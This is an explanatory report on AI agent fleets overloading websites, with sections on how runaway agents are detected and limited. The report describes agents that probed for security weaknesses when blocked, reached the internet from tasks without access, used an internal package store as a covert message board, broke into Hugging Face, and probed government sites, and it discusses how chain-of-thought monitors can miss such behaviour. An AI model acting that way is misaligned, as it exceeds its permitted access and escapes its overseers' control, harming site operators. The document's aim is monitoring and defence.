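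The published totals are not enough to show whether the agents' queries kept the service down. If the agents sent the query service 300,000 queries, all during the outage, the average would be less than one a second. That rate could be negligible or very harmful, depending on how much work each query took.

Even complete records might not allow anyone to divide the blame neatly. In the simple queue at the start of this section, raising the load from 95 to 99 requests a second makes the average wait five times as long. A client that sent four of those 99 requests each second would account for only about 4% of the traffic, but without it the whole increase would disappear. The same would be true of any other client that sent four requests a second.

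## Are AI agents worse than older bots and crawlers?

Faulty programs were flooding servers long before language models could use a browser. In October 2002, Tardis, a program that sets the clock on Windows computers, overwhelmed a web server at Trinity College Dublin when requests reached about 420 a second. According to *The Rising Tide*, a paper on accidental floods of this kind, users had set the program to check the time as often as once a minute. Requests fell substantially after the server began giving out the wrong time, presumably because users noticed and changed their settings.

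### A flood from home routers

A much larger flood of requests reached the University of Wisconsin in May 2003. The university ran a public time server, which other computers use to set their clocks. The campus network normally received at most about 40,000 packets (small units of data) a second, according to one of the university's engineers (University of Wisconsin, 2003). On 14 May the rate rose sharply. The engineers assumed the extra requests were an attack, blocked them and expected them to stop within hours. A month later, more than 250,000 packets a second were still arriving.

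The requests came from home routers made by Netgear. The company had written the address of the university's server into the routers' software, and each router requested the time once a second until it got a reply. It then waited between a minute and a day before its next request, depending on the model. Netgear had made 707,147 of these routers, and the university counted requests from more than 500,000 sources in a single day.

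Blocking the requests kept the flood going because routers that received no reply tried again much sooner. If all 707,147 routers received replies and sent a new request every ten minutes, they would send about 1,200 requests a second in total. Without replies, they could send more than 700,000 a second. The university later resumed replying, which reduced the requests from most of the routers, though hundreds apparently never received the replies and kept sending requests.

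The routers' owners had no reason to notice anything, because their internet connections worked. Netgear began releasing corrected software in July, but neither the company nor the university expected many customers to install it. The engineer guessed that half of the routers would still be in use five years later.

No published request rate for AI agents on somebody else's site comes close to this. In its busiest week, DseWiki received about one edit every 45 seconds. Agents that run on their operator's own servers are also easier to switch off, because the operator can stop them all as soon as it knows about the problem. Agent software that people run at home, such as OpenClaw, is closer to the Netgear case, because a bad default setting could reach many thousands of computers and correcting it would depend on their owners.

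### Bots that undid each other's edits

Programs have also been writing to websites for a long time. *Even good bots fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2017) studied 13 language editions of Wikipedia from 2001 to 2010. Approved bots did repetitive jobs, such as checking spelling or linking an article to its counterparts in other languages. The study counted reverts, which are edits that undo someone's work by restoring an earlier version of a page. Over the ten years, bots on the English Wikipedia reverted other bots 105 times each on average, compared with 3 times for human editors. Some pairs of bots kept undoing each other's edits for years.

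The difference looks worse than it was, because bots edit far more than people do, and reverts made up a smaller share of bots' edits than of people's. The 105 reverts were also spread over a decade, which is about ten a year. Most of the disagreements involved bots that linked articles between languages. Different people ran these bots with no formal way to coordinate them, and the language editions had slightly different naming rules. Tsvetkova and colleagues believe that the conflicts ended in 2013, when many editions began to take these links from Wikidata.

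Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing conflict and cooperation between automated software agents in Wikipedia*, repeated the analysis and rejected its main conclusion. They examined what the bots were doing in each kind of case and found that the supposed fights were overwhelmingly routine and often useful work. For example, if one bot updates a link after someone renames an article, and another bot changes it back when the article gets its old name again, the second edit counts as a revert even though both bots did their job.

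Geiger and Halfaker's method suits the question better, because a count of reverts can't distinguish a conflict from an update. The Wikipedia bots are therefore weak evidence that uncoordinated programs do much damage to each other's work. For the same reason, a count of reverts between AI agents would be a poor measure of conflict.

### Crawlers that collect training data

AI companies were already putting a heavy load on websites before agents became common. They collected training data with crawlers, programs that follow links and copy the pages they find. The 50% rise in the bandwidth Wikimedia used for images, videos and other media came largely from such programs, as Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto explain in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (2025).

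Bots made up about 35% of Wikimedia's page views but at least 65% of its most resource-intensive traffic, which consists of requests that no nearby cache could serve. Taken at face value, these figures mean that a bot's page view was about three and a half times as likely as a person's to require this kind of request.

The growing load also leaves less room for surges in human traffic. When Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, Wikipedia's article about him got more than 2.8 million views in a day, which the servers handled. But many people also played a 90-minute video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan, which doubled Wikimedia's network traffic. For about an hour, a few of its internet connections were full and pages loaded slowly for some users.

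A commenter on the article objected that Wikimedia shared the blame because it had offered no bulk download of its images for more than a decade, so considerate companies had no better way to get them. Mueller replied that scrapers also copied material that Wikimedia does offer in bulk, and that companies probably prefer tools that work on any site. Both are probably right, and a bulk download would have reduced the load somewhat.

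Newer measurements suggest that AI traffic can also make other visitors' requests take more work to serve. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026), a study of AI search agents from the server's side, cites an experiment in which other researchers added AI traffic to a caching system. The share of requests that the cache could not serve doubled when a quarter of the traffic came from AI, and tripled when all of it did.

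If AI requests had always missed the cache three times as often as ordinary ones, a quarter share of AI requests would have raised the average miss rate by only half (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.5). The rest of the increase may have come from AI requests pushing popular pages out of the cache, so that ordinary requests missed more often too.

The most quoted figures on automated traffic come from companies that sell protection against bots. Imperva put automated clients at more than 53% of web traffic in 2025, and Cloudflare put them at 57.5% in June 2026. According to *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for how websites could charge AI companies, the two figures can't be compared because Imperva counts all requests, including those to APIs, while Cloudflare counts only requests for web pages. Neither figure separates AI agents from other automated traffic. Of the crawler requests that Cloudflare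 could classify in June 2026, 52% were made to collect training data.

An independent study, *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026), found hardly any sign of agents. The researchers left their own servers open to the public from 8 January to 8 May 2026 and recorded uninvited visitors. Most were simple scraping programs, search engine and AI company crawlers, and security scanners. None clearly matched the web agents the researchers had studied, such as ChatGPT Agent.

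This is better evidence than the companies' percentages, because the researchers looked for agents specifically and weren't selling a protection service. But agents visit the sites their tasks lead them to, and few tasks would lead to a research server. The recording also ended four months before Meta released Muse. And if an agent had written a small program to download pages, the program's visits would have looked like any other scraper's.

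### How agents differ from fixed scripts

A browsing agent like those described in *FP-Agent* (2026) is slow because it needs a new model output for every step. If each step takes five seconds, the agent can load at most 17,280 pages a day. A script that sends 100 requests a second can request that many pages in less than three minutes.

However, a thousand such agents would send 200 requests a second, and a single agent can write and start the faster script, as agents did in Anthropic's queue experiment. People could already write scripts like these, but it took some skill and some time. An agent can write a new one for every task, and often nobody will read it before it runs.

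Agents can also vary their requests much more. The Netgear routers all sent the same request, and a crawler mostly follows links that already exist. An agent can fill in search forms and write its own database queries, and caches are least able to answer these requests. But agents don't always vary what they request. At Vanderbilt, they requested a single news page tens of thousands of times.

The biggest difference between AI agents and older bots may be how they respond to an error. A fixed script repeats whatever its programmer chose, which was disastrous in the routers' case but also made them easy to block. All their requests carried the same unusual port number (a label for a connection), so the engineers could block them with one rule and keep serving everyone else.

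*Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) contrasts bots that follow predefined routines with agents that interpret a page and decide what to do next. An agent may therefore recognise an outage and stop, but it may also look for another way to complete its task. *Rogue AI agents expose internet's frail foundation* (Sabin, 2026) describes an agent looking for Canadian divorce records from the early 1900s that began to test for security weaknesses when it ran into obstacles. Blocking an agent like this may only move the load to another page or site.

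Older bots could edit sites as well as read them. Tsvetkova and colleagues note that bots made about 15% of all edits across Wikipedia's language editions in 2014. Because those bots had narrow tasks, a fault would tend to produce the same mistake many times, and one program could find and reverse it. Agents word their mistakes differently each time, so somebody has to read them. For a site that volunteers maintain, this is probably a more serious change than any increase in traffic, which leaves nothing to clean up once it stops.

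Agents are easy to identify when they label themselves. *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?* (2026) could count visits by the assistants of OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity on one small site because their requests carried names such as "ChatGPT-User", which the site's network provider had verified. The provider kept these counts for only about a week, so an operator who learned of a problem months later could check them only if someone had saved them. An agent that uses an ordinary browser and gives no such name can look much like a person. Researchers are trying to recognise agents by the timing of their requests, technical details of their connections and their behaviour on a page.

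Older bots disguise themselves too. In May and June 2025, Wikipedia seemed to have far more human readers, many of them in Brazil. After updating its detection systems, the Wikimedia Foundation attributed much of the increase to bots designed to pass for people, as heise's *Wikipedia* reports. Agents make identification harder, but site operators were already struggling with it.

### Were the services already fragile?

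A sceptic can argue that agents get the blame for services that were about to break anyway. The best example is the Wikidata Query Service, which runs on a database called Blazegraph. Blazegraph has had no maintenance since Amazon acquired it in 2018, according to Wikidata's *New Database Back End for WDQS*. The service has about one incident a week that counts against its reliability targets.

In *Benchmarking SPARQL Engines on Wikidata Queries*, Patel-Schneider compared four databases and found Blazegraph significantly slower than some of the others. QLever was the fastest, and Wikidata's engineers now recommend it as Blazegraph's replacement. According to Novaknown, repairing one earlier corruption of the data took about 60 days.

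The service had also failed under scraping in January 2026, before the May outage, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Find a solution for SPARQL federation*. A scraper arrived at about 10:00 UTC one morning, and at its height most queries ended in errors. Two hours later the engineers blocked bot traffic, but the rule also stopped too many legitimate queries, so they relaxed it. When the scraping resumed and left the service "completely down", they hurriedly restored the stricter rule, which shut out a program that made two requests an hour.

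The service had about one incident a week, so the timing of the May outage alone is poor evidence that AI agents caused it. However, most of these incidents were presumably much shorter than that four-day outage.

Extra load can still harm a service that is already fragile. The query service worked for its usual users most of the time, and might have kept working without the extra load. Wikidata's engineers had known about the database's limits for years. They had tried other measures, including splitting the data so that queries needed less computing power, and regarded all of them as ways to gain time.

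Smaller organisations have even fewer options. The Engelberg Center, a research centre at New York University, interviewed people at cultural institutions about AI bots, and some were embarrassed by the quality of their equipment and their tools for working out what was happening. museum-digital (2025), a platform for museum collections, compares scrapers to a free stress test because they find pages that nobody has made efficient, which on its own site include timelines and the creation of PDF files. The comparison is fair for a team whose programmers have time to fix such pages, but a volunteer with a two-processor server may lose the site for a while.

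Some of the damage had nothing to do with weak servers. DseWiki stayed online throughout, and a faster server would only have let it accept more edits.

### Laboratories and products

Another fair objection is that the biggest incidents came from laboratories rather than from products that people use. By early October 2026, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations that its agents might have accessed their systems during pre-release tests. The main known exception is the privately run agent that Wikipedia's editors banned, and it did little harm.

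Sabin reports that some of the latest incidents in testing happened during everyday tasks unrelated to security, such as searching for divorce records. People could easily give a personal agent the same task. Jack Cable, a security researcher who helped investigate the incidents, called the agents' methods "quite limited, quite rudimentary". If he is right, some released models also have the capabilities the agents needed. However, a company that finds a problem before release has a chance to train it away.

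If laboratories turn out to be the main source, the problem should be easier to control, because a few companies run these fleets and can stop them. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its latest models after its agents had probed US government websites, according to Novaknown. The company said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again. Personal agents are harder to control this way, because stopping all of them when a few were faulty would also cut off millions of customers whose agents were working properly.

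## How can a runaway agent be noticed early?

Stopping a faulty agent without stopping all the others requires identifying it first. The agent's operator is best placed to do this because the scaffold can record every tool call, along with its input and result.

Some runaways are predictable from an agent's code. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that searches agent code for loops with no effective limit. In 6,549 agent projects, it flagged 74 suspected endless loops, and the researchers confirmed 68 by hand. A scan like this can't find an agent whose code is sound but whose task never ends, such as the one checking a rental site for someone who has already moved. Operators have to find those by watching what their agents do.

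### Repeated calls

The simplest sign of trouble is a tool call that the agent has already made. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines a loop as a repeated call with the same input and exactly the same result, so the step adds no information. OpenHands, an open-source agent program, treats an agent as stuck after the same action has returned the same result four times in a row. After three identical calls in a row, one of the eleven coding agents in *Harness Engineering* (2026) asks the user what to do. The agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) compares each call with the last 20, so it can also catch repeats with other steps between them.

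An agent checking whether a long job has finished also sets off this kind of alarm, because it makes the same call and gets the same answer until the job is done. Runs that contain a real loop can still succeed. In tests on coding puzzles where the software shortened the agents' records, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed in 48% of the runs that contained a loop and 12% of those that didn't. Stopping every looping run would have ended slightly more successful runs than failed ones.

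Exact matching misses an agent that rewords its search each time. It can also miss repeated visits to a page that displays the current time, because the result changes with each visit. And it misses programs that an agent left running in the background, because their requests don't pass through the scaffold.

### Progress towards the goal

An operator can instead measure whether the agent is making progress. *SearchOS-V1* (2026), a system in which agents gather information together, tracks how much of the requested information they have found and how much evidence they have collected. It treats the search as stalled if neither has grown over a set number of steps. For the agent filling in museum opening hours, an operator could similarly track how many museums still lack hours.

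An agent that is working properly can look stalled while it reads a long document or waits for a site to recover. Measuring activity instead of results can also make a malfunctioning agent look productive. For example, a tally of pages written would have counted every page that agents added to DseWiki as progress.

The measurement can also fail because of an ordinary programming mistake. *Bounded Loops* (2026) describes software that was supposed to raise an alarm when an agent's attempts changed nothing. It compared the agent's files with a copy saved at the start, which it never updated. Once any attempt had changed a file, every later attempt seemed to have changed something too, so the alarm could no longer go off. Six parts of the software had this fault. Operators could catch such mistakes by running a deliberately stuck agent and checking that the alarm goes off.

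Checking only an agent's final result often reveals problems too late, though it is simpler than checking along the way. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that first errors tended to come early in a run and that accuracy did not recover afterwards. It recommends checking individual steps wherever doing so takes few resources.

### Errors and spending

A rising share of failed calls is a warning sign that is easy to measure. In 21% of the runs in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, the model produced at least one output that the software couldn't read as a valid action, and this happened more often in longer runs. But a website outage makes every agent's calls fail, even if the agents are working properly. The operator should still slow the fleet down during an outage, although the agents don't need repair.

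The error count does not reveal most damage to content, because a site will accept a wrong opening hour without returning an error. *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (2025) notes that conventional online services usually produce an error code when they fail, whereas an agent can drift away from its task without producing one.

Spending is a useful second check because most operators already watch it. *SPOQ* (2026), which describes a system for running several coding agents at once, reports that one runaway agent used about $15 worth of model output before anyone noticed. It estimates that ten or more such agents could cost over $100 an hour, and recommends a first warning at 80% of the budget. *Token Budgets* (2026) lists 63 incidents in which agents overran their budgets, though such a list can't show how often this happens.

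A high cost does not always indicate a runaway agent, since a difficult task can cost as much, and the recorded cost may be too low. According to *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), software that counts only the attempts it keeps will leave out failed attempts that the operator also paid for. In the system it describes, background checks and memory functions are not included in any task's cost. More seriously, the bill reflects the model's work but not the load on the website. Once an agent has written a program that requests a page every second, running it costs the operator almost nothing.

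### Many agents on one site

These checks all fail if each agent behaves normally and the harm comes from the number of agents. The messages on DseWiki averaged about five per name. If each name had been a separate agent, a monitor that watched agents one at a time would have detected little.

To notice many agents converging on one site, the operator has to combine the records of the whole fleet and count how many different agents contact each site. Popular sites and the company's own package store would always top that list, so it is better to compare each site's count with its own past. A hundred agents on Wikipedia is normal, but a hundred on a dormant wiki that none of them visited last month is worth a look. A new batch of tasks that share a source can cause the same pattern harmlessly, and this method would miss load spread thinly over thousands of small sites.

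According to Willison's timeline, the heaviest editing came about three weeks after the first lists of links appeared on DseWiki. Counting the agents on each site might have given OpenAI up to three weeks' warning.

### A running sum

For any of these signals, the operator has to decide how high is too high. A fixed limit on calls per minute is awkward, because a low limit sounds the alarm at every short burst and a high one misses a moderate rise that lasts for hours. A running sum, known to engineers as CUSUM, adds up the excess over time. At the end of each minute, the monitor calculates

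S = max(0, S + x − baseline − slack)

Here x is the number of calls in that minute, the baseline is the usual number, and the slack is the excess the operator is willing to ignore. S starts at zero and can't fall below it, so a quiet night doesn't delay an alarm the next morning.

Suppose an agent usually makes 40 calls a minute, the slack is 10, and the alarm sounds when S rises above 100. If the agent jumps to 100 calls a minute, S grows by 100 − 40 − 10 = 50 each minute. It reaches 50 after the first minute, 100 after the second and 150 after the third, when the alarm sounds. The table shows what happens at other steady rates.

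| Calls per minute | Change in S each minute | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | −5, so S stays at 0 | Never |
| 55 | +5 | 21st minute |
| 60 | +10 | 11th minute |
| 100 | +50 | 3rd minute |
| 200 | +150 | 1st minute |

One minute with 140 calls adds 90 to S, which is not enough to set off the alarm, and S returns to zero after nine ordinary minutes. Two such bursts within five minutes would set off the alarm, even if the agent had only started two large but legitimate jobs.

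The slow loop at 45 calls a minute never sets off the alarm, although it makes 64,800 calls a day and all of them may be useless. With a slack of 2 instead of 10, the loop would add 3 a minute and set off the alarm in the 34th minute. But a healthy agent that made 45 calls a minute for that long would set it off too.

Counting only repeated calls helps more. Suppose a healthy agent repeats about two calls a minute, and the operator applies the same formula to repeated calls, with a baseline of 2 and a slack of 3. If all 45 calls a minute in the slow loop are repeats, each minute adds 40 and the alarm sounds in the third minute.

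Tracking the fleet's total calls can also reveal a small change that affects every agent. If 200 agents each go from 40 to 45 calls a minute, the total rises from 8,000 to 9,000. If the agents vary independently, their random ups and downs partly cancel out in the total, so the slack and the alarm level need to be only about 14 times as high (the square root of 200) as for one agent, or about 141 and 1,414. Each minute then adds about 859 (1,000 minus 141) to the running sum, and the alarm sounds in the second minute. Copies of one model often act at the same moment, so a real fleet would need more slack.

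### How often the alarms are right

Studies from 2025 and 2026 tested more elaborate detectors. *Unsupervised Cycle Detection in Agentic Applications* (George, Ray and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 1,575 recorded runs of a stock-market assistant, 57 of which had "bad cycles", in which the agents repeated steps without making progress. A detector that looked for repeated sequences of calls caught 88% of the bad cycles, but about 70% of its alarms were false. A detector that compared the text of the results caught 91% but raised 267 false alarms, partly because it rated the price histories of different companies as similar. A detector that required both signs caught 86%, and 38% of its alarms were false. These figures use the thresholds that worked best on those same runs, so the detectors would probably do worse on new ones.

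In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) tested monitors on agents that served simulated airline and shop customers. The best single signal was how far the model's internal activity strayed from its activity in successful runs. Given a failed run and a successful one, this monitor rated the failed one as more suspicious 79% of the time. A loop detector did so 67% of the time, which was worse than counting steps (72%). Most of these agents failed by giving up too early, which is the opposite of running away and doesn't require any repetition. Many operators rent their models from another company and can't see the internal activity.

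An operator can also have a second model judge the record of a run. In Naagarajan and Streif's test this was useless, because the judge called 99% of the runs failures. In *StepShield* (2026), which looks for rogue behaviour, a judge model caught 95.4% of the bad runs and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the good ones. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. A forbidden action appears in the record, but success with the simulated customers in Naagarajan and Streif's test depended on the final state of a database, and successful and failed runs could end with the same polite message.

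All these detectors have trouble with rare events. The last column of the table, calculated from the two columns before it, shows how many alarms would be correct if one run in a hundred were bad. The 63% is also calculated from the shares of correct alarms that Naagarajan and Streif report.

| Detector | Bad runs flagged | Good runs flagged | Correct alarms if 1% of runs are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
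| Repeated call sequences (George and colleagues) | 88% | 8% | 10% |
| Similar text (George and colleagues) | 91% | 18% | 5% |
| Both together (George and colleagues) | 86% | 2% | 30% |
| Internal activity (Naagarajan and Streif) | 63% | 10% | 6% |
| Judge model (*StepShield*) | 95% | 6% | 15% |
| Fixed rules (*StepShield*) | 86% | 78% | 1% |

The studies looked for different kinds of bad run, so the table is not a ranking. But even the judge model in *StepShield* would produce about 65 alarms a day in a fleet with 1,000 daily runs, and only about ten would be real. Checking all 65 alarms at ten minutes each would take one person about 11 hours. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using such a monitor to decide which runs a person should review first.

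False alarms matter less if the response is mild. *RADAgent* (2026), an agent for processing genetic data, responds to a suspected loop by prompting the model to sum up and finish. This happened 14 times in six sessions and ended the loop 12 times. A needless prompt does little harm to a healthy agent, so an operator can use a sensitive detector to trigger prompts and a stricter one to stop agents.

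### Monitors that read a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, so the operator can check the reasoning as well as the actions. In chain-of-thought monitoring, a second AI system examines both. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists deception, cheating, sabotage and destructive behaviour among the things the company's monitors look for.

OpenAI already had such monitors before its incidents in the summer of 2026, but it did not run them on the cybersecurity tests that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. It says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is believable because the agents wrote quite openly about what they were doing. However, OpenAI says it used hindsight during its investigation to make its monitor better at catching these kinds of behaviour. If the current system includes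 those improvements, its success on the old records is weak evidence that it would catch something new. OpenAI has not said how many false alarms the system would have raised.

A model's written reasoning doesn't always accurately show what drives its behavior, as Fortune (2026) points out, citing research by Anthropic and others. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had designed its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions.

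Reasoning monitors are much more likely to catch an agent that writes about getting around a rule than a fleet that accidentally overloads a site while following all its instructions. An agent may write sensible reasons for retrying a slow page, and a thousand agents may each write the same ones. A background program produces no written reasoning for a monitor to check.

OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects worrying activity. The most severe alerts page responders at any hour, and responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also working on ways to end a test automatically if nobody responds.

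The most useful part of this rule is that, in cases of doubt, nobody has to prove that an agent is dangerous before pausing it. But the two half-hours add up to an hour, in which a background program that sends 30 requests a second would send 108,000. So the rule works better for problems that build up over days than for a sudden flood of requests.

Close monitoring also takes a lot of computing power. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that a new OpenAI monitor, which examines the model's internal activity as it produces each token, increases the computing power needed by about 20%.

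OpenAI also offers its customers a monitor, but the company's *Misalignment monitoring* warns that it "can miss issues or flag legitimate activity". The monitor checks actions while the agent keeps working, so an action may be complete before the monitor flags it, and stopping the agent doesn't undo it. It doesn't cover one of the company's older APIs. It focuses on consequential steps, such as sending sensitive data or making destructive changes, and viewing a page a million times may not count as one.

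### The warnings of May and June 2026

An alarm helps only if it reaches somebody who understands it and can stop the agents. On 12 May, an agent in training left a note for other agents in OpenAI's internal package store. By 26 May, agents were reaching the internet from tasks that were not supposed to have access. According to OpenAI, an internal team saw both kinds of behaviour around that time, almost six weeks before the store broke down. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the agents' improvised message board, or how much it mattered.

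Another warning came on 27 June, when a security tool reported unusual network activity. Responders traced it to agents in a cybersecurity test that were using the store as a message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the on-call staff decided they didn't need to stop the test. Heavy activity continued for another week and brought down the store on 4 July. The company resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and the break-in at Hugging Face began four days later.

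Detection worked in June, and responders confirmed that the activity was real. Under the new rule, they would have been expected to pause the test a week before the outage, provided that somebody had classed the alert as severe. This is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI hasn't published how many similar alerts were harmless, and staff who deal with mostly false alarms will sometimes dismiss a real one.

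Pressure to finish the tests may also have played a part. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that two employees had told executives that models were not being properly monitored during testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. The newspaper based this account on messages it saw and on unnamed workers.

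### What the site's operator should measure

A site's operator can't see an agent's reasoning, its budget or its other visits. The obvious measure, the number of requests each client sends, can be badly misleading.

Suppose a client sends a database one query every ten seconds, and each query takes a minute to answer. That is only 8,640 queries a day. In a sample of one request in 128, like the one in which Wikimedia's engineers missed a scraper in May 2026, it would appear about 68 times. But six new queries arrive in the minute that each one takes, so six of the database's workers (processes that each handle one query at a time) are always busy with this client. In general,

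busy workers = requests per second × seconds of work per request

Compare this with a client that sends 100 requests a second, each of which takes a hundredth of a second.

| | One slow query every 10 seconds | 100 quick requests a second |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per day | 8,640 | 8,640,000 |
| Appearances in a 1-in-128 sample | 68 | 67,500 |
| Work per request | 60 seconds | 0.01 seconds |
| Workers kept busy | 6 | 1 |
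| Server time per day | 144 hours | 24 hours |

Suppose a client making quick requests sends a thousand times as many as a client making slow ones, but the slow client uses six times as much server time. Ranking clients by number of requests would put the quick client first, even though blocking it would free only one of the database's eight workers. Ranking them by server time would put the slow client first, and blocking that one would free six.

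A sample is good enough for this ranking if it records how long each request took. The 68 sampled queries took a minute each, and 68 × 128 minutes is about 145 hours, almost exactly the true figure. The problem is harder if the client uses many addresses. If the slow queries were spread over 1,000 addresses, the sample would contain fewer than one for every ten addresses. Unless agents carried a signed identity, the operator would then have to group requests by another shared feature, such as the form of the query. According to Wikimedia Phabricator, the engineers have since begun looking for better ways to analyse the query service's traffic as it arrives.

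Server time can also be misleading. In an overload, everyone's queries take longer, partly because they wait for one another, so clients that aren't causing the problem start to look like heavy users. Processor time or the number of records read is a fairer measure than response time. A heavy user isn't necessarily faulty, either. A researcher's monthly export may be the largest load on the server for an hour, and the operator may be glad to provide it.

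On DseWiki, the scarce resource was the moderator's time, so a ranking by server time would have helped little. But the wiki had been so quiet that it could have emailed its moderator about every edit. That might have prevented the nine-day delay between the first lists of links and the first deletions, though the moderator would still have had no way to reach anyone who could stop the agents.

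## What limits can an agent's operator set?

An agent's operator can stop it once somebody notices a problem, but that may not happen until the next morning, and some damage sets off no alarm. Limits that the operator sets in advance keep the damage small in the meantime. Before choosing them, it helps to decide how much damage would be tolerable.

### From tolerable damage to a limit

Suppose an operator checks a fleet's work every eight hours and is willing to clean up at most 100 bad edits each time. If 2% of its edits are bad, the fleet can make

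100/(8 × 0.02) = 625 edits an hour

If every edit might be bad, it can make only 100/8 = 12.5.

Even if the 2% is right, the higher figure allows slightly too many edits. It would produce an average of 100 errors per eight-hour period, so about half of the periods would go over 100. If errors are independent, a limit of about 510 edits an hour would keep the number of errors at 100 or below in about 98% of periods.

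Shared faults are a bigger problem, because copies of one model tend to fail together. Suppose that in one period out of a hundred, a misread date format spoils every edit. At 625 edits an hour, the agents make 5,000 bad edits in that period, 50 times the tolerable number. The average per period rises only from 100 to about 149, so an operator who plans by averages would mostly miss the risk.

Planning for the expected error rate makes sense when the operator has a long record to estimate it from and can reverse bad edits in bulk. Planning for the worst case is better when an action can't be undone, as with emails and orders, or when the model, the instructions or the task is new. It is also fairer when others have to clean up, as on a wiki that volunteers maintain.

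A limit of 12.5 edits an hour is too low for many jobs, but more frequent checks allow a higher one. With a check every half hour, the fleet can make 200 edits an hour and leave at most 100 bad edits between checks. Each check can cover a random sample of the edits. If a fault spoils a fifth of them, a sample of 20 will miss it only about 1% of the time. The same sample will miss a 2% error rate two times out of three, so small samples can catch big shared faults but will often miss ordinary mistakes.

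An operator can set the software to pause the whole fleet of agents after 100 unchecked edits. At most 100 unchecked edits can then build up, even if the reviewer is ill.

### Token buckets

An hourly limit also needs a rule for bursts. If a program allows 625 edits in each clock hour, a fleet can make 625 just before ten o'clock and another 625 just after. Engineers often use a token bucket instead. (The tokens here are permits to act and have nothing to do with the tokens of text that a model processes.) The bucket starts with b tokens, and every action uses one. New tokens arrive at a rate of r per second until the bucket is full again at b. When it is empty, the next action has to wait. In t seconds, a client can therefore carry out at most

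b + r × t actions

With b = 50 and r = 1, an agent can make 50 requests at once and one a second after that, or 3,650 in the first hour and 86,450 in the first day. The initial burst is 1.4% of the first hour's total and almost none of the day's. The bucket's size therefore matters mainly in the first few seconds, while the refill rate determines how much a persistent agent can do overnight. The operator who tolerates 100 edits in eight hours could use a bucket of 20 that refills at 10 an hour, since 20 + 8 × 10 = 100.

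A token bucket limits only the rate of an agent's actions, so an agent stuck in a useless loop will keep using every token it gets. The operator therefore also needs to cap the total number of actions per day or per task. Delayed actions can also pile up and continue to run at the permitted rate long after anyone wants them. The operator can avoid this by discarding actions that have waited too long.

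### Limits on retries

Retries need separate limits because they multiply when a service is already having trouble. Software that retries once a second will do so 86,400 times during a day-long outage. If it instead waits one second after the first failure and doubles the wait after each further failure, up to ten minutes, it will retry about 150 times.

In *HiveMind*, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) describe a program that applies backoff and several other limits to agents that share one model provider's API. They built it after they started 11 coding agents at once and three failed because of dropped connections and server errors. They believe all 11 would have finished if the agents had started five seconds apart.

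Agents whose requests fail together will also retry together unless their waits differ. HiveMind adds a random delay to each wait, but the delay is never longer than the initial wait. If the initial wait is one second, 700 agents that failed together will retry within a few seconds of one another. This short spread is enough for HiveMind because it also caps the number of requests open at once. Software without such a cap can choose the whole wait at random. If it spread the 700 retries over a minute, they would average about 12 a second.

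An operator can set a retry budget, which limits retries to a share of the traffic, for example one retry for every ten new requests. Backoff only delays retries without limiting their share, and every new request starts again with a short wait. On the server that can handle 100 requests a second, three attempts at each of the usual 80 requests raised the load to 240. With this budget, the load would be at most 88, and the server would have room to clear its queue. In a chain of five programs that each keep to this budget, one request turns into at most 1.6 on average instead of 243. The disadvantage is that some requests will fail during a brief fault when another attempt would have succeeded.

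The retry budget has to include tool calls that the model repeats, or the agent will make retries that nobody counts. Software may not recognize a reworded call as a repeat, so the simplest approach is to count every call to a site that has just returned errors.

Retrying an edit or an order can also duplicate it. In *Bounded Autonomy*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built a system that checks the current state of the record or order before retrying. It repeats an action only after confirming that the earlier attempt did not go through, and if it can't find out, it doesn't try again.

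A circuit breaker stops all calls after repeated failures. By default, HiveMind's does this when at least half of the last 20 requests have failed. It blocks all calls for ten seconds, then lets one through as a test. If the test succeeds, normal work resumes. Otherwise, the breaker blocks calls for another ten seconds.

During an outage, 200 agents that share one breaker would send the service one test request every ten seconds, rather than the 20 a second they would send if each had its own. Bad wiki edits cause no errors, so the operator could make the breaker count edits that other users have reversed.

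### Caps on spending and writing

Most software for running agents can cap what the agents spend. *Budget*, a documentation page from Docker, whose tools run programs in isolation, describes limits on money, tokens of text and working time. A run that crosses a limit stops with a message that names it. But runs have no budget by default, so the caps protect only operators who set them.

A single limit rarely works for every kind of runaway agent. AWS, Amazon's cloud company, recommends separate limits for each cycle of the agent's loop, each task and each day. A limit per cycle catches a sudden loop, and a daily limit catches use that is only slightly too high at any one time. AWS also recommends a cap on tool calls, which protects websites more directly than a cap on spending.

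Billing alerts are too slow to limit an agent's spending. Microsoft's *The economics of agent optimization* points out that they usually rely on billing data instead of checking each request as it comes in, so an agent in a retry loop can keep spending until the next check.

The way a limit refuses requests can also affect whether the agent stops sending them. According to Cloudflare's *Spend limits*, the company's gateway returns code 429 once the money for a period has run out, and blocks further requests until the next period starts. Websites use the same code for rate limits, and a lot of software responds to it by waiting and trying again. If a daily budget runs out at nine in the morning and the software retries once a minute, it will make 900 pointless attempts by midnight. These do little harm, but a message that the budget is gone would give the agent a reason to stop.

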